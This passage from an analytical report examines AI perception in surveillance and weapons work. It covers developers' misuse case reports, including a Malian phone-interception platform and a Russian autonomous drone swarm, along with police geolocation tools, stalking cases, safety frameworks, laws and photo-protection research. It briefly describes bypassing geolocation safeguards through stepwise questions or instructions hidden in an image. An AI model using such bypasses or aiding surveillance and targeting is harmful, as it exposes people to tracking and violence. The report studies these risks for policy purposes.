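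AI may also have contributed by increasing the number of targets. Feldstein argues that operators now have very little time to check whether each target is legitimate. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare a target with recent satellite images, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. A team of 63 analysts could do that in one eight-hour shift. That is a lot of work, but the U.S. military could manage it, especially for fixed sites that it could check before the war began. Haste may help explain why nobody repeated the check in the final days, but it does not explain why a note from 2019 was still missing from the main database in 2026.

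Mistakes of this kind also happen without AI. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed human error. Lawfare argues that the fault at Minab lay in how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not it uses AI. This is a persuasive account of the original error, but it gives too little weight to the staff who expected Maven to catch it.

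Better use of machine perception might have prevented the strike. A model that compared each target's description with the latest satellite image could plausibly have detected a football pitch inside a supposed military compound. If it had flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, checking those 50 by hand would have taken analysts 25 hours, at half an hour each. Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them. He thinks the greatest danger is failing to check results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

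## Case reports from surveillance and weapons work

People who use a company's AI model to build surveillance systems or weapons leave a record of what they asked it to do. This record can show which part of the work they needed help with, which strike counts and hit rates rarely do. The largest public collection of such cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations using Claude models that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

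Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It doesn't say how many similar users tried and gave up, and it can't count those who used another company's model. So nobody can tell from these cases how common such projects are or how often they succeed. Anthropic sees what users type and what Claude answers, but it seldom sees what happens afterwards.

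The surveillance and weapons cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not the Mythos models, which were the best at locating photos in Anthropic's tests. The cases may therefore understate the demand for that ability.

### What AI supplied

In the table, "seeing" means interpreting images, video or sound, or writing software that does so.

| Case | Seeing | Linking and summarising text | Writing software | Drafting documents |
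|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malian interception platform | Software to match voices | Left to a local model | Main use | None reported |
| Chinese religious-affairs desk | None reported | Main use | None reported | Main use |
| Iranian domestic surveillance units | None reported | Analysis of 155,216 tweets | Main use | Some reports |
| Chinese targeting of Uyghurs in Syria | Unclear: Claude helped locate people | Main use | Databases | Recruitment messages, reports and bids |
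| Iranian files on US naval positions | Scripts for requesting satellite images | Main use | Data-collection software | Targeting handbooks |
| Yemeni rocket cell | Unclear: the rocket had homing guidance | Research | Main use | None reported |
| Russian drone swarm | Camera guidance software | None reported | Main use | None reported |
| Chinese software against air defences | None reported | None reported | Main use | Targeting instructions |
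| Chinese anti-torpedo system | None reported | Comparison with US systems | Parts of the control software | Main use |

None of these cases, as Anthropic describes them, clearly involves Claude itself recognising a person or a target in a picture. Users mostly wanted Claude to do the work of an analyst, an engineer or a clerk. This counts against the idea that image recognition was what they lacked, and supports the broader argument that the cost of labour has limited surveillance.

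The pattern partly reflects which users Anthropic can observe. A police force can buy a specialised face recognition system, and the purchase won't appear in Anthropic's records. Claude also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling, while the company's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. Both effects make engineering look more important relative to recognition. However, an agency's ability to buy good face recognition is also a reason to doubt that perception is its bottleneck.

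### One person in place of a team

One Claude subscriber in Mali, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, did the work of an engineering department in building a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, infer secret meetings and check people against the national biometric register. The part that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer requires a warrant.

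Recognising a voice is a form of perception, since it turns sensor data into an identity. But an agency with an excellent voice-matching model would still need someone to connect it to three phone networks and a population register, and Claude supplied that engineering. The platform uses AI models on its own computers to write its dossiers. When Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost access to Claude, but the agency kept the platform.

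The state can also act on what it learns. Anthropic cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch as reporting that Malian security services have detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures, though it doesn't link any of those cases to Lakana 360.

A Chinese religious-affairs desk used Claude to replace analysts. One operator used it to turn sources in several languages into dossiers on Catholic cardinals, the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan exiles and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each dossier followed a template that included scandals and other leverage. According to Anthropic, a unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

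Anthropic estimated that one of its simulated cases would take 2.5 hours to read. If "thousands" means 2,000 and each investigation would take an analyst that long, the work would occupy roughly 28 full-time analysts. A single operator would have about five minutes per investigation, too little to check much of it. The desk could therefore have saved a great deal of labour even if many of its dossiers contained mistakes.

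Two linked Iranian units used Claude for analysis and engineering. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude built a web interface for that unit's case-management system, in which a person's file lists their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts and has a tab labelled "action". The unit also ran an analysis of 155,216 tweets that named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At five seconds per tweet, one person could have read them all in about 27 working days, so the analysis saved a modest amount of work for an organisation with seven departments.

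The other unit, in the city of Qom, had Claude build tools that linked phone numbers and social media accounts to names. Face recognition can also identify people when an agency has only a picture, but an agency that has a phone number may not need one.

An operator working in Chinese, possibly a contractor for state security, wanted to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army but spoke no Arabic. Software other than Claude collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude matched identities across platforms, as in Anthropic's simulated account-linking test, and profiled people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble or separation from their families. It then drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

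Claude also helped this operator locate specific individuals and Uyghur businesses. Unfortunately, Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude worked from photos or messages, and this is the surveillance case where photo geolocation is most likely to have mattered.

Another account, apparently working for a commercial surveillance vendor, gave Claude the text of about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic banned the account during the project's pilot stage and gives no accuracy figures. In Anthropic's own test on old Twitter posts, the better models typically found the right metropolitan area, which would be precise enough for this kind of sorting.

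Sometimes an agency doesn't need to locate anyone. A Chinese state security bureau asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, most of which organisers have to announce so that people can join.

### Files on US warships

An Iranian actor used Claude to compile handbooks on US naval forces, with recommendations for targeting. The material included transponder identifiers for ships and aircraft and a list of public websites that exposed naval movements. The actor also collected the names of US personnel from the captions of public military photographs, which did not require recognising faces.

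Image analysis may have come later, since the files included scripts for requesting commercial satellite pictures. A handbook can show which ships matter and where they tend to go, but an attacker would need new images to get a recent position, because a ship travelling at 20 knots can be almost 900 km away after a day. Anthropic reports no attack that used the handbooks.

The same account was used to design parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combines number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Unlike ordinary number-plate reading, the platform would connect a car with the phones travelling in it.

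### Rockets, drones and air defences

Anthropic describes six weapons cases. In four of them, the actors were designing weapons or military software and already had expertise and access to hardware. They had therefore overcome two obstacles that would stop most groups.

A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and on two missile programmes, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km. It ran several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. One wrote code to steer and stabilise the vehicle, another did research, and a third reviewed the code. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, since members returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

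The rocket was supposed to home in on its target at the end of its flight, so a perception failure is possible, but the control software or the hardware could equally have been at fault. Anthropic doesn't give a cause and has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. New rockets often fail early tests, so one failure is weak evidence of how much Claude helped. The cell has an offline simulation toolkit, which it can keep using without access to Claude.

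Perception was much more important to a Russian project to build a swarm of attack drones. The developers, whom Anthropic describes as a small freelance team, trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine. It sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly", with a list of Russian systems the drones should not attack. Claude wrote the software that coordinated the drones and steered them by camera. A small onboard language model would choose whether to attack, observe or return. The design let it select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval.

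A classifier with only those two labels has no obvious way to label a civilian. It would have to give a person walking down a street one of the two labels or ignore them. A weapon that acts on its own classifications could kill someone because of such an error.

The team started in mid-May 2026 and, by August at the latest, had tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic reports no armed flight. The case shows that a few freelancers wanted such a weapon and could assemble much of its software within about three months, but it doesn't show that the classifier worked. In Anthropic's simulations, the models' software seldom hit low-contrast vehicles even when the vehicles had been marked for it, and telling an enemy from a friend is a further problem.

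The other two design projects involved little or no image recognition. One Chinese researcher built about 16 software modules that analysed an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts and ranked which to suppress first. The default scenario eventually included 12 targets in Taiwan, including major air bases and an early-warning radar site. Air bases don't move, so for such targets the software mainly addressed the "target" step of the kill chain. Another Chinese user had Claude draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a proposal of more than 200 pages.

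In the last two cases, one user gathered public information on microwave weapons, and the other, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to seek magnetometers, several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft and other goods. At least part of this buyer's difficulty was obtaining materials.

### A stolen drone-vision kit

What an actor steals can show what it values more directly than what it asks a chatbot. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, stole the complete development kit for a company's drone-vision system. It spent several days taking the system apart to learn about its architecture, hardware and suppliers, and about an unannounced product. The group also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Anthropic says the group seemed particularly interested in firmware for drone control and AI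 vision.

The theft is good evidence that a well-resourced intelligence service considers drone vision worth stealing. Russia might have wanted to copy the system, find ways to defeat it, or identify its suppliers. Only the first motive would suggest that Russia's own drones lacked adequate perception. The same group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, so drone vision was one of several interests.

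If the group aimed to copy the system, the theft also suggests that a general AI model was not yet a full substitute for a finished product. The group used Claude throughout its hacking operations and could have asked it to write vision software from scratch, but it apparently considered a tested system with known hardware worth the extra trouble.

The group also gained access to victims' live camera streams, which gave it coverage that better recognition could not have supplied.

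### Homes identified from interior photos

Police use of image geolocation is the clearest case of AI supplying perception. In emails obtained by the news site 404 Media, the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department discuss GeoSpy, a tool that works out where a photo was taken from clues such as architecture and vegetation. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* calls these the first confirmed purchases of the tool by law enforcement. Miami-Dade's cybercrime bureau described its use as a pilot and wrote that early testing "shows promise for developing investigative leads".

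Graylark Technologies, which makes the tool, has since renamed it Raven and added the ability to identify a home from a picture of its interior. TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Graylark's chief executive started with a photo of a washing machine and dryer. Raven picks out distinctive details and looks for the same property in other pictures, even if nobody has posted the original photo. Its results quoted listings on the rental sites Airbnb and Vrbo, and another demonstration suggested that it also used the property site Zillow.

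Raven's usefulness depends on which homes have pictures online. In a hypothetical example, it recognises 80% of the homes pictured in its collection.

| Where someone took the photo | Share of homes in the collection | Chance of identifying the home | With perfect recognition | With twice the coverage (at most 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private home | 5% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| A short-term rental | 90% | 72% | 90% | 80% |

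Limited photo coverage is the bottleneck for private homes, so a better model would add little there. Better recognition would help more with rentals, which need photos to attract guests. The tool should work best in the trafficking cases for which the chief executive promotes it, because short-term rentals can be crime scenes in those cases.

The companies that host the photos can also affect how well such a tool works. TechSpot reports that Airbnb has technical measures to limit automated copying and was reviewing the case, and that Zillow's terms forbid such copying. If the sites could keep their photos out of Raven's collection, the tool would identify fewer homes, even with equally capable AI.

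The purchases show that police departments see value in the technology, but not how often it leads officers to the right home or the wrong one.

### Stalking and doxxing

GeoSpy was open to the public before police bought it. Some users asked for help stalking specific women, according to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*. The company's founder pushed back against the requests, and GeoSpy closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. Malwarebytes' *AI tool GeoSpy analyzes images and identifies locations in seconds* notes that the tool could not always provide an address and might only narrow a search to a few square miles.

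These requests are direct evidence of people who had a motive but lacked a location, though they are not confirmed attacks. In theory, perception matters most for this group. The requests give some support to the warning in Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, which lists doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and covert surveillance among the immediate risks of AI geolocation.

Restricting a tool to police and businesses excludes many would-be stalkers, but not all. TechSpot reports that dozens of police officers face accusations of using number-plate readers, including Flock's, to stalk women. Such officers would already have access to a network of cameras that can recognise a car whenever it passes, so they wouldn't need any recent advance in AI.

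In other stalking cases, AI played a different part:

- A Massachusetts man allegedly stalked a professor for seven years and created a chatbot in her likeness that gave strangers her home address, as described in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*.
- A New York man allegedly harassed a woman with AI-generated nude images and fake social media accounts, according to the US Department of Justice's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge* (2026).
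- ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a man whom prosecutors charged with violent stalking, as reported by Yona, in *DOJ Indicts Violent Stalker Allegedly Encouraged by ChatGPT*.

In the Massachusetts case, the chatbot gave out the victim's address, so other people could turn up at her door without searching for her. The chatbot did not need to find the address because its creator presumably already had it.

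Cases like these are weak evidence about how often stalkers use AI to find people. A victim will notice fake images and messages from strangers, but may never learn that someone used AI to recognise her street in a photo. Prosecutors can also prove harassment without establishing how the defendant obtained an address. Court records therefore probably overrepresent the uses of AI that victims can see.

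### Reports from OpenAI and Google

Other developers describe a similar mix of text analysis, planning and paperwork. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes users, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, who asked ChatGPT for designs and promotional text for monitoring tools but did not use it for the monitoring itself. One asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by Uyghurs it classed as high-risk. Such a system could track people across a country without cameras. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had built it, and calls its evidence a "limited snapshot".

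ChatGPT was of little use when the information wasn't public. One user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and another asked who funded an account that criticised the Chinese government, but the model found neither answer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a later case in which a user asked for a concept for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. The model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

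OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on a campaign against dissidents. The campaign included a website that published personal information about more than 20 of them. It already used AI, but the reports still described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A government may respond to cheaper analysis by attempting more work with the same staff, so falling labour costs need not produce smaller surveillance agencies like the religious-affairs desk.

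Images play only a minor role. Another group, probably based in China, uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile so that ChatGPT could personalise an email, which required the model to read text from a picture. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that malicious users mostly do research and solve technical problems, as other users do. In one unusual case, an attacker asked for photos of the person using a target's computer because they wanted to know its exact model, not where the person was.

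The agreement between the three companies is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all of them sell general assistants and none can observe how people use specialised recognition systems or models that run on someone else's computers. The Chinese status reports mentioned local copies of the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen, and the Malian platform also runs on local models. A security service that wanted to search private photos or camera footage with AI would have good reason to do this on its own machines, where no developer could report it.

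## Whether safety frameworks and laws should track perception

Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they measure before a release and the safeguards they will apply if a model crosses a threshold. None of these three companies' frameworks has a category for locating, identifying or targeting people.

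### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity, for example, needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI also studies five "Research Categories" that do not yet meet its conditions for tracking. They include nuclear weapons and long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

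OpenAI is revising the framework. In August 2026, the company found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on rules for its new practices. The changes announced so far cover monitoring, alignment and security during training. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, also from August, lists the same tracked abilities as before.

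OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the difference that tracking a capability makes. For cybersecurity, the card states which threshold Astra reached and which protections followed. Its vision section reports how safely Astra handled disallowed requests that combined text and images. A model can do well on that test by refusing, no matter how good it is at finding people, so the test could miss a large improvement in that ability.

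Anthropic (2026) lists the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy up to version 3.3 (May 2026). Recent changes concern chemical and biological weapons, AI that speeds up AI research, and outside review of the company's reports. Anthropic's tests of geolocation and drone software are therefore separate from its thresholds, and a high score does not automatically trigger any action. Its weapons filters, for instance, were a response to misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does require Risk Reports on its models, which could cover surveillance without a new threshold.

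Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, lists similar risks. But companies that sign it must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A signatory could decide that mass surveillance is such a risk.

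California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a much lower bar for severity than OpenAI does. It covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or assault if a person did it. An AI system that hunted down and killed a crowd by itself could fall under this definition, but a person who used AI to find the victims would not. According to OpenAI (2026), its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the catastrophic risks in this law and the systemic risks in the EU's, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach.

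A category that one company adopts can eventually bind others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so a badly drawn category could also end up in law.

### Laws aimed at machine perception

Governments have regulated some kinds of machine perception directly. In January 2020, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, to any country except Canada. The rule covered only software that was specially designed to train a neural network for this purpose and that had a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, along with particular methods for processing the examples and finding matches.

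This narrow definition excluded most commercial mapping software, but newer technology could easily fall outside it too. For example, it does not cover a general vision-language model that finds the same object after a typed request. The control was also temporary, meant to give the United States time to seek agreement from other exporting countries. It expired after a year unless the department renewed it, as it did in 2021 and 2022. A rule based on what software can do would stay relevant longer than one based on how it works, but it would also cover many more harmless products.

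The EU AI Act bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. It also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

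The Act's rules on biometric identification apply to identification based on features of a person's body or behaviour. Police therefore need an exception to recognise a suspect's face in a live crowd, but the rules do not cover working out where the suspect lives from the windows and street lamps in a photo, although data protection law still may. Matching people by their clothes may also fall outside the biometric definition, as Nguyen and colleagues warned about image-search tools. The Act also excludes military uses such as drones and target lists, where mistakes in perception can kill people.

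### Limits on use and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's usage policy restricts what customers may use its models for. It forbids developing weapons and using the models for facial recognition or tracking a person's location without consent, though the company can relax some rules for selected government users. The new weapons classifiers help enforce the policy, but Anthropic expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. For instance, a film crew could use software that keeps a camera pointed at a moving car.

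A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a company can keep such limits when a powerful customer objects. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted AI for "all lawful purposes" and objected to negotiating individual uses. Tensions rose after US forces reportedly used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By mid-February, the Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could force military contractors to remove Claude from sensitive work. At the end of the month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would apply the label, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

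Neither of Anthropic's limits has a clear boundary. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, pointed out a gap in the limit on fully autonomous weapons. Under a strict definition, it does not cover a system that generates thousands of targets for a person to approve, even though such a system has automated most of the choosing. The officers who described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets were using a system of this kind.

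The two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a model, so a perception threshold would not have settled the dispute. They could have agreed completely on how well Claude reads a satellite image and still disagreed about who decides. Thresholds are better suited to detecting that an ability has changed before customers discover uses for it.

### OpenAI's criteria applied to perception

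OpenAI has published five criteria that a risk must meet to become a tracked category. There must be a plausible causal pathway to severe harm, and tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The harm must be severe, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also be "net new", meaning that it was not possible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost with earlier tools, such as those available in 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

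| Criterion | Photo geolocation | Person re-identification | Visual tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Measurable | Mostly passes | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Only through mass use | Only through mass use | Only with very many weapons |
| Net new | Passes on cost and skill | Mostly fails | Fails for armies; doubtful for small groups |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Depends on what follows | Depends on what follows | Passes |

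All three abilities meet the first criterion, because each can complete a step in an attack or in a campaign of repression. Geolocation is the easiest to measure, because researchers can test a model on unpublished photos and score how far its guesses are from the true locations. However, nobody has shown to what extent better scores lead to more harm. Re-identification scores depend heavily on clothing and image quality, and simulated drone flights poorly predict performance in combat. Biological capabilities are similarly hard to measure, but OpenAI still tracks them, using automated tests as proxies and checking those tests with "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies. The equivalent of a deep dive for geolocation would be a trial that gave some investigators AI and others only ordinary tools.

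The severity threshold is harder to meet. If, hypothetically, each photo located to within 1 km carried a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a grave injury, two thousand injuries would require two million located photos. The best models succeed on roughly 24% of Flickr pictures, so users would have to submit more than eight million. A popular chatbot could process that many, but the injuries would come from thousands of separate crimes by people with different motives. OpenAI's definition is unclear on whether such a total counts, while California's excludes it because its limit applies to a single incident.

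OpenAI's treatment of persuasion suggests that the company would leave these harms out of its framework. It removed persuasion in 2025 because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and it argued that many of them needed society-wide solutions. Harms from surveillance can fall short of that definition too. A government that used AI to find and silence every independent journalist in a small country might injure few of them and cause little measurable economic damage, so the harm would score low on both of OpenAI's measures. An ability that falls below the threshold for severe harm may therefore still be unsafe, and OpenAI says that its other safeguards cover many harms below that threshold.

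Geolocation looks new against a 2021 baseline. Skilled investigators could already locate difficult photos then, but an untrained person could not get comparable help in minutes. PIGEON, a purpose-built system that beat strong GeoGuessr players, came two years later. Re-identification looks less new because specialised face recognition was already very accurate by 2019. General models have added more to account linking and software engineering than to recognising people in pictures. Visual tracking is older still, since missiles and consumer drones could follow a marked object well before 2021. A model might help a small group write its own tracking software, but the group could instead buy guidance modules that cost $50 to $100, which limits how much the model adds.

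The last criterion depends on what someone does with the output. A strike is immediate and irreversible. A stalker who learns a home address will still know it later, though the victim may be able to move. Mass surveillance builds up over months or years, which gives courts and voters some chance to stop it in countries where they have that power.

The criteria are much harder to meet when they must all apply to the same actor. AI geolocation gives a stalker a new ability, but the harm falls far below OpenAI's threshold. An army can cause severe harm with drones, but it had visual tracking long before general AI models. The closest fit is a violent government that uses a general model to locate or identify people on a scale its analysts could never have managed. The scale and cost would then be new, and thousands of people could be gravely injured.

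Yet that government could run an open-weight model on its own computers, as the Malian surveillance platform does for part of its work. A threshold at OpenAI would then have little effect on that government. Under the current criteria, none of the three abilities clearly qualifies for its own tracked category, though geolocation comes closest.

The strongest reply is that testing each ability separately understates the danger. Geolocation can narrow a search enough to make weak face recognition useful, and autonomy could let a few people direct many machines. OpenAI defines its High threshold for cybersecurity partly by whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A comparable threshold for physical attacks would depend on whether a model lets a small group find and strike many people without the staff this used to require. That test would cover perception along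 with planning, engineering and drone control.

### Refusal and judging the context

A threshold's usefulness depends on the safeguards it triggers. The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse all requests to locate photos, or to name nothing more precise than a country. But this also blocks a tourist who wants to know which monument is in an old family picture. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) argues that models should vary the detail of their answers. A photo of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas was probably meant to show the place, so a model can name the location. A photo of a political protest may expose the people in it, so the model should give less detail.

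Yang and colleagues built VLM-GeoPrivacy, a test of whether models make this distinction, using 1,200 real photos. Human annotators decided whether a model should decline, name only the city or country, or give the exact location for each photo. Two annotators independently labelled 200 photos, and their agreement on this question was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models in two ways. One used multiple-choice questions with a summary of the annotators' rules, and the other was an ordinary request for the photo's location. The table shows how often some of these models matched the human decision.

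| Model | Choosing from a list, with the rules | Answering an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 45.3% |
| o3 | 53.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open-weight) | 26.8% | 46.8% |
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% |

No model matched people even half the time when answering an ordinary request. GPT-5 gave too much detail for 47.6% of the photos and too little for only about 7%, but it did almost 20 percentage points better when it was given the rules. Some of the problem may therefore be that developers had not told their models what to do, which is easier to fix than an inability to understand the situation. This does not hold for every model, since Qwen's did worse than chance on the list.

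Yang and colleagues also tried asking for the country first and then the city, and hiding the instructions in a second image. They found models vulnerable to such attacks. A safeguard that determined users can bypass still prevents some accidental exposure, but it should not count for much in a safety case about stalkers.

Yang and colleagues deliberately chose sensitive and difficult photos, so the 47.6% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 oversteps in normal use. Most of the photos are sensitive because they include bystanders or other people. Only 2.5%, about 30 photos, are categorized as indoor or outdoor private spaces. The test therefore provides little evidence about homes, where correctly identifying the location may do the most harm.

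Yang and colleagues' rules withhold the location of politically sensitive events by default. At a protest, this protects the crowd but obstructs a journalist documenting police violence. A secret policeman may upload the same photo as the journalist and ask the same question, and a model given only the photo and the question cannot distinguish the two users, however well it has learned social norms.

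### Protecting the picture

People can also alter a photo before they post it. This works against any model that later sees the photo, including an open-weight one, and doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

In *GeoShield*, Liu, Jia and colleagues change a picture's pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. Their system first has an AI model describe the picture without geographical clues. It converts the picture and the description into lists of numbers and subtracts one from the other to get a rough estimate of the location information. It also marks revealing objects, such as towers and street signs. It then adjusts the pixels to change the location information while keeping the rest of the description accurate. In one example, a model placed an unprotected street scene from Brazil within 3.4 km of the true spot. After the pixels were adjusted, it guessed San Francisco, more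 than 10,000 km away, but still described the trees, parked cars and power lines.

The system designs these changes using openly available image encoders and relies on them also working against commercial models. They may not work against a future model with a different encoder, and by then the photo will already be online. They also don't prevent a person from reading the street sign.

*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) removes the clues instead. An AI model lists what gives the location away, the user chooses which items to change, and an image generator paints over them. The system then checks the new picture and repeats the process if clues remain. Without protection, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview placed 40.2% of the photos within 500 metres of their true location. VeilLens cut this to 14.6%. Jin and colleagues report that the success rate was 1.72 times as high with GeoShield, the strongest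 earlier defence, which implies about 25%.

Simply asking OpenAI's image generator, GPT-Image-2, to edit the photos cut the rate to 17.4%, so ordinary tools may already provide most of the benefit. VeilLens also explains each clue and lets users choose what to remove. The 25 participants in a trial preferred the protected picture in 71% of comparisons, but only 13 said they would use the system for everyday sharing.

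The risk of exposure also grows with each photo posted. If someone posted ten protected photos of the same street, and a model had an independent 14.6% chance of locating each, it would have a 79% chance of locating at least one. The real figure should be lower because photos of one street share many of the same clues, but frequent posters would still get much less protection than the single-photo rate suggests.

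Jin and colleagues do not claim to stop the platform itself, an expert who investigates by hand, or an attacker who already knows something about the victim. A violent former partner often has that knowledge. Neither method helps with photos already public or posted by somebody else. Widespread photo editing would also hinder investigators, who need the street signs and shopfronts in a picture of a bombing to be real.

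### Vetted access

Developers can keep a dangerous ability available to people they trust. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards against malicious users and has used a version of it for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers, then expand access for defensive work. A similar scheme could give precise locations to newsrooms and rescue services but only the city to other users.

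A vetted organisation may still have untrustworthy employees, as the stalking accusations against police officers with access to number-plate readers suggest. A vetting scheme would therefore need to record each search and have someone outside the user's unit check a sample. Vetting also favours large institutions. A freelance reporter in a repressive country may need geolocation more than a national newspaper does, but be less able to prove who she is.

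The benefit of restricting a model depends on how far it is ahead of the alternatives. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview placed 1.4 times as many photos within 1 km as the open-weight Kimi K3. In the simulated vehicle test, Opus 5's software succeeded more than twelve times as often as Kimi K3's. Restricting the best closed models would therefore hinder someone building drone software much more than someone locating a photo. Anthropic expects the gap to close, so the benefit would be temporary, which is a reason to act on weapons software now.

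### Four policy options

A separate tracked category would make developers measure perception before each release and decide in advance how to respond to the result. The tests already exist and are fairly easy to repeat. Developers can't infer perception from a model's general quality, since GPT-5 did worse than an older model in Bellingcat's tests. Waiting for confirmed harm would be a poor strategy because victims seldom learn how someone found them.

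But the category would be very hard to define. Recognising a street is part of describing a picture, so a threshold on the ability itself would soon cover most general models. The threshold might also constrain the developer less than it appears to. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must confirm that doing so adds no meaningful risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Kimi K3 is already available to download, so OpenAI could plausibly invoke this clause for photo geolocation from the start.

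Early-warning measures would avoid some of this. Developers would test perception regularly and use the results in their work on autonomy, weapons and surveillance, but no score would automatically restrict the model. OpenAI's Research Categories already cover abilities that need better tests or threat models. Anthropic plans to develop early-warning tests for military and intelligence uses of AI, and to keep testing open-weight models as a "reality check" on how much safety comes from restricting its own. But a company can publish a worrying score and do nothing, or quietly stop running the test.

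The case for controlling data and sensors is that it works whichever model an attacker uses. Police can't search for a face without stored pictures to compare it with, and Raven can't identify a home whose interior has never appeared online. Limits on how long agencies keep camera footage, warrants for searching it and rules against copying property photos would apply to open-weight models too. Anthropic likewise urges democracies to check that their laws still work when surveillance no longer requires large numbers of experts.

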